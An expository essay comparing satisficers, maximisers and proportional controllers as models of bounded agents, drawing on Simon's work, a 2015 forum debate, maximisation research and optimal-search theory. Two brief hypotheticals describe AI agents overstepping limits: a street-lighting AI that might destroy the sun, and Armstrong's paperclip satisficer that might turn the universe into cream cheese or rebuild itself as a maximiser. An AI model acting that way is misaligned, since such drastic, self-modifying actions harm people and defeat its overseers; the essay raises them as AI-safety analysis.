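# Satisficing, Maximising and Proportional Effort as Models of Bounded Agents

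## Three rules for acting, and the dispute about the third

A maximiser looks for the option with the highest value, while a satisficer accepts the first option it finds that is good enough. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use the two as rival models of how people and firms make decisions. Engineers have long worked with another kind of system, the proportional controller, whose effort is proportional to the gap between the current state and the target. A simple cruise control in a car works roughly like this, and some writers think that people do too. The dispute is over whether the proportional controller is a separate kind of agent or just one of the other two described in engineering terms.

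The choice of model matters because every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited information, time and computing ability. Someone looking for a flat, for example, cannot view every flat in the city, does not know what will come on the market next week, and loses good flats to other people while she compares her notes. An agent without such limits could list all the options, value each one and take the best, but a bounded agent needs a less demanding method. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed one called satisficing, which is based on an aspiration level, the boundary between what an agent counts as satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

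### The rules in symbols

Suppose that an agent chooses an amount of effort, u, and that the effort produces a result, x. Let f stand for the way the world turns effort into results, so that x = f(u). The rules are then:

- Maximiser: choose u so that x = f(u) is as high as possible.
- Minimal-effort satisficer: choose the smallest u for which x = f(u) is at least x_min.
- Proportional controller: set u = k(r − x).

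Here x_min is the aspiration level, and r is the reference value toward which the controller drives what it senses. The error is r − x, and the gain k is the constant by which the error is multiplied to give the effort.

Take a room with a heater that can run at anything from 0 to 10 units of power. It is 6 degrees outside, and each unit of power makes the room 2 degrees warmer once the temperature has settled, so f(u) = 6 + 2u. A maximiser of temperature runs the heater at 10 units and gets 26 degrees. A minimal-effort satisficer with an aspiration level of 20 degrees works out that 7 units will just do it, and runs the heater at 7. A proportional controller with a reference value of 20 and a gain of 0.5 does not pick a single power level at all. When the room is at 10 degrees the error is 10 and the heater runs at 5 units; when the room has reached 12 degrees the error is 8 and the heater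 runs at 4. (Where the room ends up is another matter, since a plain proportional controller tends to settle short of its reference value when something keeps pulling against it.)

The minimal-effort satisficer follows a stricter rule than the general satisficer. A general satisficer accepts any result that reaches the aspiration level, so in the heated room any power from 7 to 10 units would be acceptable. The minimal-effort satisficer must choose the smallest of these. This makes its rule an optimisation problem like the maximiser's, except that it minimises effort instead of maximising results.

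The formulas also differ in whether the agent needs to know f. An agent following either of the first two has to solve for u, so it needs to know f or at least be able to try enough values of u to find the right one. The controller's formula does not contain f. The function still affects the outcome a great deal, because effort changes the temperature, which changes the error, which in turn changes the effort, but the controller only has to take a reading, subtract and multiply.

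### Negative and positive feedback

That circle of effects is a feedback loop. The feedback is negative if the response to a deviation reduces it, and positive if the response enlarges it. Denker (2015) notes in *Feedback in Linear Control Systems including PID Controllers* that positive feedback makes errors bigger, sometimes disastrously so. "Negative" and "positive" refer only to the direction of the response, so positive feedback here does not mean praise.

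The usual example of negative feedback is the thermostat, which turns the heater on when the room gets too cold and off when the room has warmed up. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* point out that a thermostat holds its temperature despite disturbances such as doors opening and closing, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house. An ordinary household thermostat switches the heater fully on below one temperature and fully off above another, so it is not a proportional controller. It uses the same kind of feedback loop, but with a cruder rule for turning error into effort.

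In a bidding war, by contrast, each raise provokes a larger one. Suppose two bidders each want to be 10% ahead of the other. One opens at 100, the other bids 110, the first bids 121 and the second bids 133.10. The raises grow from 10 to 11 to 12.10, and the price climbs until one bidder can't or won't go higher.

Taken separately, though, each bidder uses negative feedback. It has a reference value (10% more than the rival's bid), notices an error (the rival is ahead) and acts to remove it. The bids escalate because each bidder's correction raises the other's reference value. So a system made entirely of agents that stop acting once they reach their target can still produce escalation that none of them would produce alone. The claim that started the dispute about proportional controllers is based on this possibility.

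### The exchange of January 2015

The dispute took place on an internet forum, beneath an essay by a writer using the name Vaniver, who had taken graduate classes in control engineering. The essay was the last of three on control theory and its use in psychology, particularly perceptual control theory, which the American researcher William Powers set out in his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. *Perceptual control theory*, a page in the forum's wiki, summarises the theory as the view that an organism's behaviour is a means of controlling its perceptions. A driver, for example, turns the wheel to keep the view of the lane ahead looking as it should. According to the theory, layers of such negative feedback loops account for everything from moving a finger to pursuing a career.

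Vaniver's essay claimed that controllers are a class of intentional agent separate from both maximisers and satisficers. His example came from an old conversation about an artificial intelligence in charge of street lighting. Somebody had suggested that it might destroy the sun to keep the street from being too bright, and Vaniver had suggested that it might buy some umbrellas. He argued that we should expect the milder response from a linear negative feedback controller, because its effort is proportional to the excess brightness in lumens. The example depends on the gain, k, being modest. If k were large enough, a slight glare would call for an enormous effort, and the formula by itself puts no limit on k.

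One commenter, once a keen advocate of Powers's theory on the forum, replied that they were now less enthusiastic but that the theory still explained a good deal, including why human beings are mainly satisficers and poor maximisers. The commenter argued that a person made of negative feedback loops stops pushing once the errors are gone, so people generally need positive feedback loops outside themselves, such as competition, to maximise. The commenter offered no data for this. Another reader asked whether there was any reason for people to be maximisers in the first place.

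The commenter also allowed for exceptions. Evolution does not supply a loop for everything, and where our ancestors never had too much of something, no loop registers an excess as an error. The commenter thought this was why people get hooked on fast food. The reader who had asked about maximisers was again unconvinced and pointed out that plenty of people, himself included, do not get hooked.

Vaniver objected to calling control loops "satisficers". He wanted to keep that word for what he took to be its original meaning, an agent that gets x up to a particular threshold and then stops worrying about getting it any higher. He thought control loops do something else, for which he had no good word, and tentatively suggested "proportioners", agents that put in effort appropriate to the size of the error.

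Vaniver also described a talk from a workshop on AI and ethics that he had just attended. The speaker had presented a simulated robot that would provably save a person about to fall into a hole if it could find a plan that worked. An earlier audience had asked why the robot did not try to save the person even when it knew it would fail. Vaniver thought this question was absurd if one is thinking of a maximiser or a satisficer, but reasonable if one is thinking of a proportioner. The formulas partly support him. If no available effort changes the outcome, a maximiser has no reason to prefer trying to not trying. If no available effort reaches x_min, the minimal-effort satisficer's problem has no solution. The proportional controller still responds to a large error with a large effort, because its formula does not include the chance of success.

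The commenter did not accept this reading. People have ordinary reasons for making hopeless attempts. They may not be completely certain they will fail, they may be embarrassed to be seen not trying, or they may expect to think badly of themselves afterwards. These explanations seem at least as good as Vaniver's, and a maximiser could act on any of them. The story is also third-hand, and it concerns what an audience expected of a robot rather than how hard people actually try.

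The commenter's main reply was that a control loop does bring something to a threshold, but it does so by reducing the distance from the desired value rather than by increasing a quantity. Living things, the commenter argued, do this for many perceptions at once, including some as abstract as self-esteem or social status, and they also control the balance between effort and reward. The commenter therefore saw nothing left for the term "proportioner" to explain.

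Vaniver answered with the three formulas given above, in slightly different notation. He called the minimal-effort satisficer "lazy" and noted that satisficers in general do not take effort into account. He said the controller behaves differently from the other two because it approaches the reference value gradually and reduces its effort as the disturbance fades. He suspected that most people who talk about satisficers mean something like the controller.

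By this stage, Vaniver and the commenter agreed that living things act to reduce disturbances in what they perceive, but disagreed about whether an agent that does so is a satisficer. The commenter's redescription specifies that effort ends when the distance from the desired value is small enough, while Vaniver's formula specifies how much effort the agent makes at every point along the way. The commenter was right if this extra information makes no difference to what the agent does, or if it already follows from the satisficing model. Otherwise, the new word describes something that "satisficing" leaves out.

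### Strong and weak maximising

Vaniver's essay warns that stretching the word "maximiser" can end the argument too early. In the strong sense, an agent maximises if it works out what each action would lead to, assigns values to those outcomes, compares them, and takes the action with the highest value. In the weak sense, an agent maximises if its behaviour can be described as if it did this.

Almost any behaviour passes the weak version. If we assign the value 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else it might have done, the agent has maximised value. This works for a thermostat, or for a man who decides everything by tossing a coin. It also works for the proportional controller. Suppose the value of an effort u is −(u − k(r − x))². This is never more than zero, and it equals zero only when u = k(r − x), so a proportional controller always maximises it. But the function only restates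 the controller's own rule, so nobody could write it down without already knowing the rule.

The weak sense of maximising predicts little because the observer chooses the value function after seeing the behaviour, and can choose another if the agent later acts differently. A claim that an agent maximises in this sense can be proved wrong, and is therefore informative, only if someone fixes the function beforehand and keeps to it as the situation changes. Economists who treat people "as if" they maximised can meet that condition without supposing that anybody actually does the calculations.

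In practice, the word "maximising" can easily be applied more broadly. In a discussion of *In praise of maximizing with some caveats*, a forum essay in favour of maximising, one participant said he did not take the first option that was good enough, but was not committed to finding the best one either. The essay's author agreed, and thought that pure examples of maximising and satisficing are hard to find outside contrived cases. Another point in the discussion was that one can maximise something that includes the cost of further thinking. A person who stops searching early may then still count as a maximiser. This may be a good model of search, but it has to specify the cost of thinking in advance, or it will fit every stopping point equally well.

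Control theory has the same weakness. Vaniver conceded that enough control loops can implement any function, so saying that a mind runs on them no more limits what the mind can do than naming a program's language limits what the program can do. The wiki page *Perceptual control theory* similarly objects that the theory does little to narrow down the space of possible minds. An advocate of controllers can add a new loop or reference value for each observation that doesn't fit, just as an advocate of maximising can rewrite the value function.

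### Telling models apart

To say that two models differ in kind, then, one needs something firmer than the fact that they have different names or different formulas. Three questions will serve:

1. Do they predict different behaviour in the same situation?
2. Do they need different information and computation?
3. Do they respond differently when circumstances change?

Suppose the afternoon sun has warmed the room to 23 degrees and the machine can now cool as well as heat. The maximiser of temperature heats at full power. The minimal-effort satisficer does nothing, because the room is already above 20 degrees. The proportional controller has an error of −3 and starts cooling. But these agents differ in their aims as well as their rules. The maximiser's aim is as much warmth as possible, the satisficer's is at least 20 degrees, and the controller's is to hold the room at 20. A maximiser whose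 value function peaked at 20 degrees would start cooling too. When two models differ in behaviour, it is therefore necessary to check whether the rules or the aims explain the difference.

Information and computation matter even where behaviour is identical, because a bounded agent is short of both. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on types of optimisation, distinguishes selection processes from control processes. A selection process picks from explicitly given possibilities, as a filter does when it accepts some items and rejects others. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, has to turn feedback from its sensors into movements of its actuators. A car's cruise control also uses little information, since it senses the car's speed but not the slope of the road or the headwind.

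Vaniver's example was a finger pressing a button. Finding the joint movements that get the finger there with the least effort is a hard computation, and he suspected that the nervous system never performs it. It may just move each joint in a direction that brings the finger closer, and correct as it goes. But somebody, or some process such as evolution or learning, had to find a gain that suits the car or the arm, and that gain in effect stores some knowledge of f. Vaniver also acknowledged that a controller has to be specially built to weigh gambles and look ahead, whereas an agent that maximises expected value ordinarily does both.

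The question about changing circumstances distinguishes models that happen to agree at one moment. If someone opens a window, the controller's reading falls, its error grows and its effort rises, even though it has no information about the window itself. A minimal-effort satisficer that calculated its 7 units with the window shut will now leave the room below 20 degrees, unless it detects that f has changed and recalculates. If the price of fuel doubles, a maximiser that weighs comfort against cost will turn the heating down. The proportional controller has no term for price, so it will carry on as before until something alters its gain or reference value. As with weak maximising, and for the same reasons, the models have to stay fixed while the circumstances change.

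The answers may not all agree. In a later reply under the same essay, Vaniver granted that controllers and maximisers can imitate each other rather well, and that people who call one superior usually mean that it is more intuitive or takes less space to write down, and seldom that it reaches a different conclusion. If he is right, a difference in behaviour may be hard to find once the aims are properly matched, and the case for a separate class will have to rest more on what the agent needs to know and how it copes with change.

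## Satisficing as Simon defined it

Simon's case for satisficing also began from what an agent needs to know. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) set out to replace the all-knowing "economic man" of economic theory with a bounded agent. The paper contains the model to which "satisfice" and "bounded rationality" both refer, but Simon introduced the first term only in 1956 and the second in 1957, as Giarlotta and Petralia point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024). The 1955 paper had nearly 24,000 citations on Google Scholar by September 2023.

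### What classical choice requires

Simon first listed the elements of a theory of rational choice. The agent has a set of possible actions, each of which may lead to one or more outcomes. A pay-off function, V, gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent also has some information about which outcomes may follow from which actions, possibly including their probabilities.

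The classical rules for choosing an action depend on what the agent knows. If it knows exactly what each action leads to, it takes the action with the highest pay-off. If it knows only the probabilities of the outcomes, it takes the action with the highest expected pay-off, which is the average of the possible pay-offs weighted by their probabilities. If it doesn't know the probabilities either, it can take the action whose worst outcome is the least bad.

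To choose between two jobs this way, a person has to list everything that might follow from taking each one, in enough detail that nothing unforeseen can happen later. She has to put a value on each of these futures and be able to say of any two which is better, or that they are equal. To use expected pay-offs, she also needs a probability for each future. Simon wrote that there was a complete lack of evidence that people do, or can, make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He conceded that introspection does not settle the question, because the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious.

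Simon's evidence for the alternative was also informal. He called it "casual empiricism" and did not claim that people always use the simpler methods he described. He showed that a less demanding kind of choice is possible and gave everyday reasons to think it is common, but he did not measure how common it is.

### Good enough instead of best

Simon's main simplification was a pay-off function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The boundary is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology.

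Simon himself raised the obvious objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so when she is offered $16,000 she doesn't know whether anyone will ever offer $25,000. His other answer was that the two-valued function may be a fair approximation to a more detailed one, if extra money matters much less to the seller once she has enough. In the first case she wants more money but settles for less because of what she knows when she has to decide, while in the second she hardly cares about the difference.

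When each outcome is valued only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, the agent looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory result, so the agent does not need probabilities. The test is strict, because an action with even a one in a thousand chance of an unsatisfactory outcome fails it.

The agent also needs less information. It can start with a rough idea of where its actions lead and refine it only for the actions that look promising. Once it finds a satisfactory action, further inquiry cannot improve the choice, because no pay-off is higher than 1.

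Simon thought chess players often choose the first move they find that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. Suppose White, on the 20th move, wants to reach such a position by about the 30th. She picks a promising move and works through Black's replies. If they all lead to positions she recognises as won, she plays the move. If any of them doesn't, she tries another move. Simon tested the method on two middle-game positions. With roughly 32 choices per move, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. He needed to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences in each position.

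Two positions are not much evidence, and the saving depends on a chess player being able to recognise many of the won positions well before checkmate. Otherwise the search will run much longer and may fail. She only has to notice when a position changes from won to drawn, or from drawn to lost, so she does not need a precise score for every position.

If several moves win, the agent needs a way to pick one. Simon suggested that it take the first satisfactory option it examines, which completes the search rule that people now call satisficing. Suppose the house seller receives offers of $13,500, $14,800, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order. She takes the $16,000. If the last two buyers had come in the opposite order, she would have taken the $25,000. A maximiser who saw all four offers together would take the $25,000 in either case.

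So the rule predicts a definite choice only when we know the order in which the agent meets its options. For the house seller, the buyers determine the order. In chess we have no theory of which moves a player will consider first, so if two moves both force checkmate, we can't use the rule to predict which she will play, as Simon acknowledged.

### Several goals at once

People usually want more than one thing from a choice. Simon's example was a person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. Under classical theory, she must put all of these on a single scale, which means deciding how much salary she would give up for a better climate or more prestige. Simon instead gave each goal its own threshold. An option is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where Vᵢ is its pay-off for goal i and kᵢ is the threshold for that goal.

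Setting a fixed threshold for each attribute saves the agent from having to compare unlike things, but it also rules out trading one attribute for another. Suppose a job-seeker wants at least $50,000 a year and a journey to work of no more than 40 minutes. A job paying $51,000 with a 35-minute journey passes, while one paying $90,000 with a 45-minute journey fails, even though many people would gladly travel the extra ten minutes for another $39,000.

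Simon applied the same device to groups and to uncertainty. A group can accept a plan that meets every member's threshold without deciding whose interests count for more. An agent that does not know which of several outcomes an action will produce can treat the possible outcomes like separate goals and require each to reach the minimum.

### Aspiration levels that move

Nothing so far ensures that a satisfactory option exists. A seller who holds out for $15,000 in a town where nobody will pay more than $13,000 will never sell. Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level depend on experience. The level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has difficulty finding them. A seller who gets three acceptable offers in her first week starts to ask for more, and one who has had none in two months lowers her price.

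Simon called this a "vague principle". It gives the direction of the change but not its size or speed, which he and James March later tried to capture in equations. He also thought that people might well raise their aspirations at a different rate than they lower them. Even so, the principle solves two problems. Falling aspirations eventually make some option satisfactory, and rising ones reduce the number of options that pass, so the choice among them matters less.

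An agent can also keep its aspiration level unchanged and look for more options. Simon described agents that rely on this as more persistent. He had seen similar behaviour when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the given options, and tried to invent safer ones.

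Simon agreed that we could calculate exactly how persistent an agent should be if we could measure pay-offs and the cost of finding new options in the same units. In an appendix, he worked out the optimal acceptance price for a seller who knows the chances of every future offer. But he argued that agents do not generally know these costs or have weights for combining their different goals. He thought the simpler models were useful precisely because agents lack this knowledge. These models still left room for some calculation, since an agent might adjust its aspiration level rationally, so he thought it important to say which level of decision a model describes.

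### The organism and its environment

The 1955 paper is mostly about the agent. In a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon turned to the agent's environment. Miłkowski (2016) writes in *Models of Environment* that the structure of the environment was one of the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality.

Simon imagined a simple organism whose only need is food. Food lies at scattered points, and the organism can see only a short way ahead and go only so long between meals. It wanders until it sees food, then goes and eats it. Let p be the proportion of points that have food, n the number of new points that come into view with each move, and m the number of moves the organism can make before it is too late. If the food is scattered at random, the chance that the organism doesn't see any in time is (1 − p)ⁿᵐ.

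Suppose one point in 1,000 has food, each move brings 100 new points into view, and the organism has 50 moves to find food. It starves about 0.7% of the time. With 100 moves, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. But if food is ten times as rare and the organism has 50 moves, it starves about 61% of the time. The organism follows the same rule in all three cases and never compares one meal with another. Its environment and reserves determine whether such a simple rule is good enough.

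Simon extended the model to organisms with several needs and found that they too could manage without a single scale of value. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". A foraging model can't support so general a claim, because its result depends on assumptions about how plentiful food is. But the model does show that we can't infer from an organism's survival that it was maximising anything.

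### Three agents with one name

Writers now use "satisficer" for at least three different agents. One follows Simon's search rule and takes the first option it finds that reaches its aspiration level. Another, the minimal-effort satisficer, spends the least effort that will reach a threshold. A third is indifferent among all outcomes at or above a threshold. It maximises a value function that is 1 when x ≥ x_min and 0 otherwise.

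They can choose differently even in the heated room from the previous section, where the aspiration level was 20 degrees and 7 units of power were just enough. An agent using Simon's rule stops at 10 units and 26 degrees if it tries the settings from the top down, and at 7 units if it tries them from the bottom up. The minimal-effort satisficer chooses 7 units whatever the order. The indifferent agent's value function assigns the same value to 7, 8, 9 and 10 units.

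They differ further under uncertainty. Suppose the weather may turn cold, so that 8 units have a 95% chance of keeping the room at 20 degrees or more, and 10 units have a 99% chance. The indifferent agent now prefers 10 units, because its expected value is the probability of reaching the threshold. If another setting offered 99.9%, the agent would choose it, however much fuel that setting burned. Neither 8 nor 10 units passes Simon's strict test, since either may fail, so an agent using that test looks for another option or lowers its aspiration level. The minimal-effort satisficer cannot choose until somebody specifies how high the probability of reaching the threshold must be.

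The indifferent agent is therefore a maximiser with an unusual value function, and the minimal-effort satisficer minimises effort subject to a constraint. Only Simon's search rule, as he stated it, is not an optimisation problem. The 2015 exchange mixed these meanings. The sense of "satisficer" that Vaniver took to be the original is closer to the indifferent agent than to the house seller, who may care very much about getting a higher price but does not know whether one is coming. He then wrote down a formula for the minimal-effort satisficer.

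Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a related problem in the same year. We tend to think of a satisficer as doing the minimum required to reach its goal, but we rarely say what it should minimise. He imagined an artificial agent that values paperclips and needs an expected utility of only 0.5. It can reach this by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. It could also write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction before pressing the button, send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese, or rebuild itself as a maximiser, all of which are compatible with its goal. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, and that anyone who wants "minimum required" behaviour has to put it in deliberately.

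This applies most directly to the indifferent agent, since every action that reaches the threshold is equally good for it. It affects Simon's search rule less, because the order of search settles the choice, but observers who do not know that order are hardly better off. The minimal-effort satisficer avoids the problem only if someone defines effort, because the action that takes the least effort can depend on the definition. A man who has to be across town by nine spends the least money by walking but the least energy by taking a taxi.

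Most people have other things to do with their time, so they probably would not write the fan fiction unless they valued fan fiction. But then their other preferences keep them from doing something strange, and the threshold contributes nothing to that.

### Maximising as a personality trait

Psychologists use "satisficing" and "maximising" in yet another way. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire meant to measure people's tendency to look for the best option. Respondents rate how far they agree that, for example, they never settle for second best, keep checking other channels while watching television, or find it hard to choose a present for a friend. These examples reflect the three things the scale covers, which are high standards, searching through alternatives and difficulty in deciding. Schwartz and colleagues found that people with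 high scores tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

In the best-known study of the trait, Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz (2006) gave students a maximising questionnaire in the autumn of their final year and followed them as they looked for their first jobs. High scorers found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than low scorers did, but they were less satisfied with the jobs and felt worse throughout the search, as *A New Look at the Impact of Maximizing on Unhappiness* recounts. The researchers did not assign students to search in a particular way, so the result does not establish that searching harder raised the salaries or caused the unhappiness. Ambitious students might both score higher and apply for better-paid work.

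Later disputes were largely about what the questionnaire measures. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) used their own scale, on which high scores were mainly associated with high standards, and did not find that maximisers were less satisfied with life. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed 11 measures and proposed separating the goal of choosing the best from the strategy of searching through alternatives. On their account, regret and difficulty in deciding may be causes or results of maximising but are not part of it. Cheek and Goebel (2023), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, also objected to counting "decision difficulty" as part of maximising, because they thought it was really indecisiveness. If they are right, the original scale partly measured indecisiveness, and it is unsurprising that indecisive people feel worse about choosing.

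Researchers do not agree that satisficing is the low end of the maximising scale. Vargová, Zibrínová and Baník (2020, *The way of making choices*) measured it as a separate tendency in a sample of 514 people in Slovakia. People also do not seem to have one fixed level of maximising. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022, *Maximize when valuable*) surveyed 530 people and found that the same person maximises more in some areas of life than in others. Two smaller studies, with 162 and 106 participants, traced the difference to how much people valued the task.

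The most recent meta-analysis appears to be *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022), which Cai and Mo still cited as the recent one in *Too Many Doors, and Too Few* in October 2026. Belli and colleagues combined 683 effect sizes from 108 papers, covering 47,245 respondents, to find out when maximisers are worse off. The deficit in wellbeing was smaller when circumstances let people concentrate on the process of choosing rather than on the outcome. The complexity of the choice had some of the effects they expected but not others.

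The goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching through alternatives also seem to have different effects. Shim, Shin and Lee (2024), in *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making*, describe a meta-analysis in which searching was associated with lower wellbeing, while wanting the best had a weaker and sometimes positive association. But in their own survey of 264 unmarried working adults in South Korea, people who searched more for a partner or a career were slightly more satisfied with life, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.15 respectively. This was one survey in one country, but it is a reason not to assume that people who search a lot are always less happy.

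Cai and Mo surveyed 1,036 Chinese young adults who were choosing a career, and found that difficulty in deciding was lowest for those who saw about 6.5 occupations as open to them. For stronger maximisers, difficulty was lowest at a smaller number of options. The rise in difficulty beyond the lowest point is uncertain, however, because most of the curve disappeared when Cai and Mo removed the most extreme 2.5% of cases at each end.

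None of this tests Simon's claim, which applied to everyone. As Cheek and Schwartz explain, he argued that people cannot make the best possible decision in the way economic theory supposes, because they have limited ability to process information and may face practically unlimited options. The trait varies between people, but everyone has those limits. A student who applies for forty jobs and compares every offer may score high on the Maximization Scale, but she has still examined only a tiny fraction of the world's jobs and knows little about how any of them would turn out. In Simon's terms, she is a persistent satisficer, or one with a high aspiration level.

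The questionnaires also omit the order in which an agent meets its options and the point at which it stops, which are what Simon's rule concerns. They cover people's standards, habits and feelings instead. Behavioural records come closer to testing the rule. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More* (2025) used 2022 shopping records from Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace, to measure how people search. To test Simon's rule with such records, one would also need to know each shopper's aspiration level before the search began and check whether the shopper bought the first product that reached it.

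## Whether satisficing is maximising with search costs

A seller who takes the first good offer may be doing exactly what a maximiser would do, if waiting for another offer costs her something. Economists have often treated satisficing this way. In *The Economics of Information*, George Stigler (1961) argued that a buyer should keep looking for a lower price only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of looking. Giarlotta and Petralia put the argument in general form: choosing becomes ordinary maximisation again once an agent's utility includes the cost of its own calculations. They mention this as one possible reason economists were slow to take up Simon's approach.

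### The lowest offer worth taking

In the appendix to Simon's 1955 paper, a house seller who knows the chances of every future offer sets an acceptance price each day. She sells if the highest offer that day is above her price, and otherwise she keeps the house and sets a new price for the next day. Waiting costs her nothing in this version, but there is a last day on which she is certain to sell. The best acceptance price for any earlier day is the amount she can expect to get by waiting and setting her later prices well.

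Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. On the last day she takes whatever comes, which is 50 on average, so the day before she should accept anything above 50. That day she has a half chance of selling at an average of 75 and a half chance of waiting and getting 50 on average, which makes 62.5 overall. Her acceptance price is therefore 62.5 two days before the end and, by the same reasoning, about 69.5 three days before.

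Other versions drop the deadline and charge the searcher a fixed cost, c, for each offer. Suppose she could have z now. The chance that the next offer beats z is (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it beats z by (100 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two, (100 − z)²/200. She should keep looking while this is more than c, and stop when it is less. Her reservation value, the lowest offer she should accept, is therefore the z for which

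(100 − z)²/200 = c.

If each offer costs 2, z is 80, and if each costs 8, z is 60. An observer would see the seller with the lower cost refuse every offer below 80 and take the first one at or above it, as Simon's satisficer does with an aspiration level of 80.

We can check that 80 is best by comparing it with other aspiration levels when each offer costs 2:

| Aspiration level | Offers needed, on average | Average price accepted | Price minus search costs |
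|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |

A seller who misjudges the level doesn't lose much unless she sets it far too high. With a level between 60 and 90, she nets at least 75 on average, compared with a best possible average of 80. With a level of 99, she would need 100 offers on average and would spend 200 to get 99.5.

Satisficing does not match optimal search in every problem. Radner points out in *Satisficing* that the best policy is an aspiration level when the searcher knows the distribution of offers and pays a constant cost, but that in other fairly simple problems no aspiration level describes it. Suppose a seller doesn't know which of two markets she is in. In the poor market every offer is 40, while in the rich one offers are 50 or 100 with equal probability, and each offer costs her 2 to obtain. If her first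 offer is 40, she knows she is in the poor market and should take it. If it is 50, she knows she is in the rich market and should refuse, because the next offer has an even chance of being 100. A seller who follows this policy is maximising but not satisficing, because any aspiration level that accepts 40 would also accept 50.

### What the seller would have to know

Once the seller has an acceptance price, she only has to compare each offer with it. But Simon observed that to find the best acceptance price, she needs practically the whole probability distribution of offers for every later period. He thought that a seller without this information would settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She sets her aspiration level well above a price at which she is sure she could eventually sell, then adjusts it to the offers she gets, without calculating probabilities.

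The satisficer and the maximiser may hold out for the same price and still react differently when something changes. Suppose both want 80 and each offer costs 2 to obtain, and the cost then rises to 8. The maximiser lowers her price to 60 at once. The satisficer has had no new failures, so she keeps asking for 80 until a run of poor offers leads her to lower her price. Now suppose the cost stays at 2 but ten offers in a row are below 80, which happens about 11% of the time. The satisficer lowers her price. The maximiser knows the distribution, so she attributes the ten offers to bad luck and still wants 80.

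This test works only if the maximiser has no deadline and nothing to learn. With a deadline, her acceptance price falls every day even if she knows the distribution of offers. If she is unsure of the distribution, ten poor offers are evidence that the market is worse than she thought, and she may be right to ask for less. So a seller who lowers her price after failing to sell could be a satisficer or a maximiser. A change in search costs is more informative, as long as the researcher knows the seller has noticed it.

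Radner recommended that theorists stop working out optimal policies for ever more complicated problems and instead study how well satisficing does. In one of his models, a manager can attend to only one activity at a time. That activity tends to improve, while the others tend to get worse. She always attends to whichever is doing worst, a habit people call "putting out fires". If she has two activities, and each gains 3 points a week on average with her attention and loses 1 without it, she ends up dividing her time equally, and both improve by about 1 point a week.

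Radner counts the business as surviving if no activity ever falls to zero. He found that if any way of dividing the manager's attention gives the business some chance of surviving forever, putting out fires does too, though it may not give the best chance. The model assumes that the activities rise and fall independently and that the average gains and losses never change. But the manager needs no forecasts, and we can explain why her business survives without showing that she is maximising anything.

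### Deciding how to decide

Counting the time and effort of thinking as part of an agent's problem also makes the problem harder. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of a saver deciding how much to put away for retirement. Working out the best sum takes time and effort, so she should first choose a method for doing so. Choosing a method also takes time and effort, so she should first decide how to choose one, and so on without end. Economists such as Sidney Winter and John Conlisk have raised the same regress against the idea that agents optimise their own information-gathering or thinking.

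One answer, which Thorstad traces to Barton Lipman, is that the series of problems eventually settles on a limiting problem that contains every option the agent has, including every way of deliberating. A rational agent takes the best option in that problem. Philippe Mongin offered a different kind of result, in which all the problems above a certain level lead the agent to the same basic action. Thorstad doubts that either is very relevant to bounded agents. The limit typically lies beyond an uncountable number of steps, and for a real saver each further level takes more effort to think about and is less useful.

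Jon Elster's solution to the regress was to stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad replies that this does not end the regress, because a satisficer still needs an aspiration level, an order in which to examine options and a way of adjusting her aspirations, and she can deliberate about each of these. He instead treats each level as a separate problem with its own solution. A person faces only the levels at which she can make choices, and at a high enough level it is usually best not to deliberate. Radner, writing as a modeller, similarly thought that one eventually reaches a level where it is no longer fruitful to assume that the agent is searching optimally.

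The regress arises only for agents that choose their methods. A house seller who asks for the price her neighbour got has an aspiration level without having deliberated about what it should be, and that is enough for Simon's theory to describe her. But for the same reason, the regress doesn't arise for someone who maximises only in the weak sense, without calculating anything. It is therefore an objection to the claim that people work out how much searching is worthwhile, but not to the claim that they search about the right amount.

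### Leaving the optimisation to something else

If the agent doesn't do the optimising, something else has to. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) defines a standard for such agents. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it faces. The program doesn't have to represent that it is the best one. Among programs of the form "accept the first offer of at least t", the best has t = 80 when each offer costs 2. That program contains the number 80 but no probabilities or search costs.

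Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) applied this idea to human psychology in *Resource-rational analysis*. They look for the mental procedure with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the time and effort it uses, and then compare it with what people do. On this approach, a satisficer can simply follow a well-chosen rule, while the researcher works out which rule maximises net benefit.

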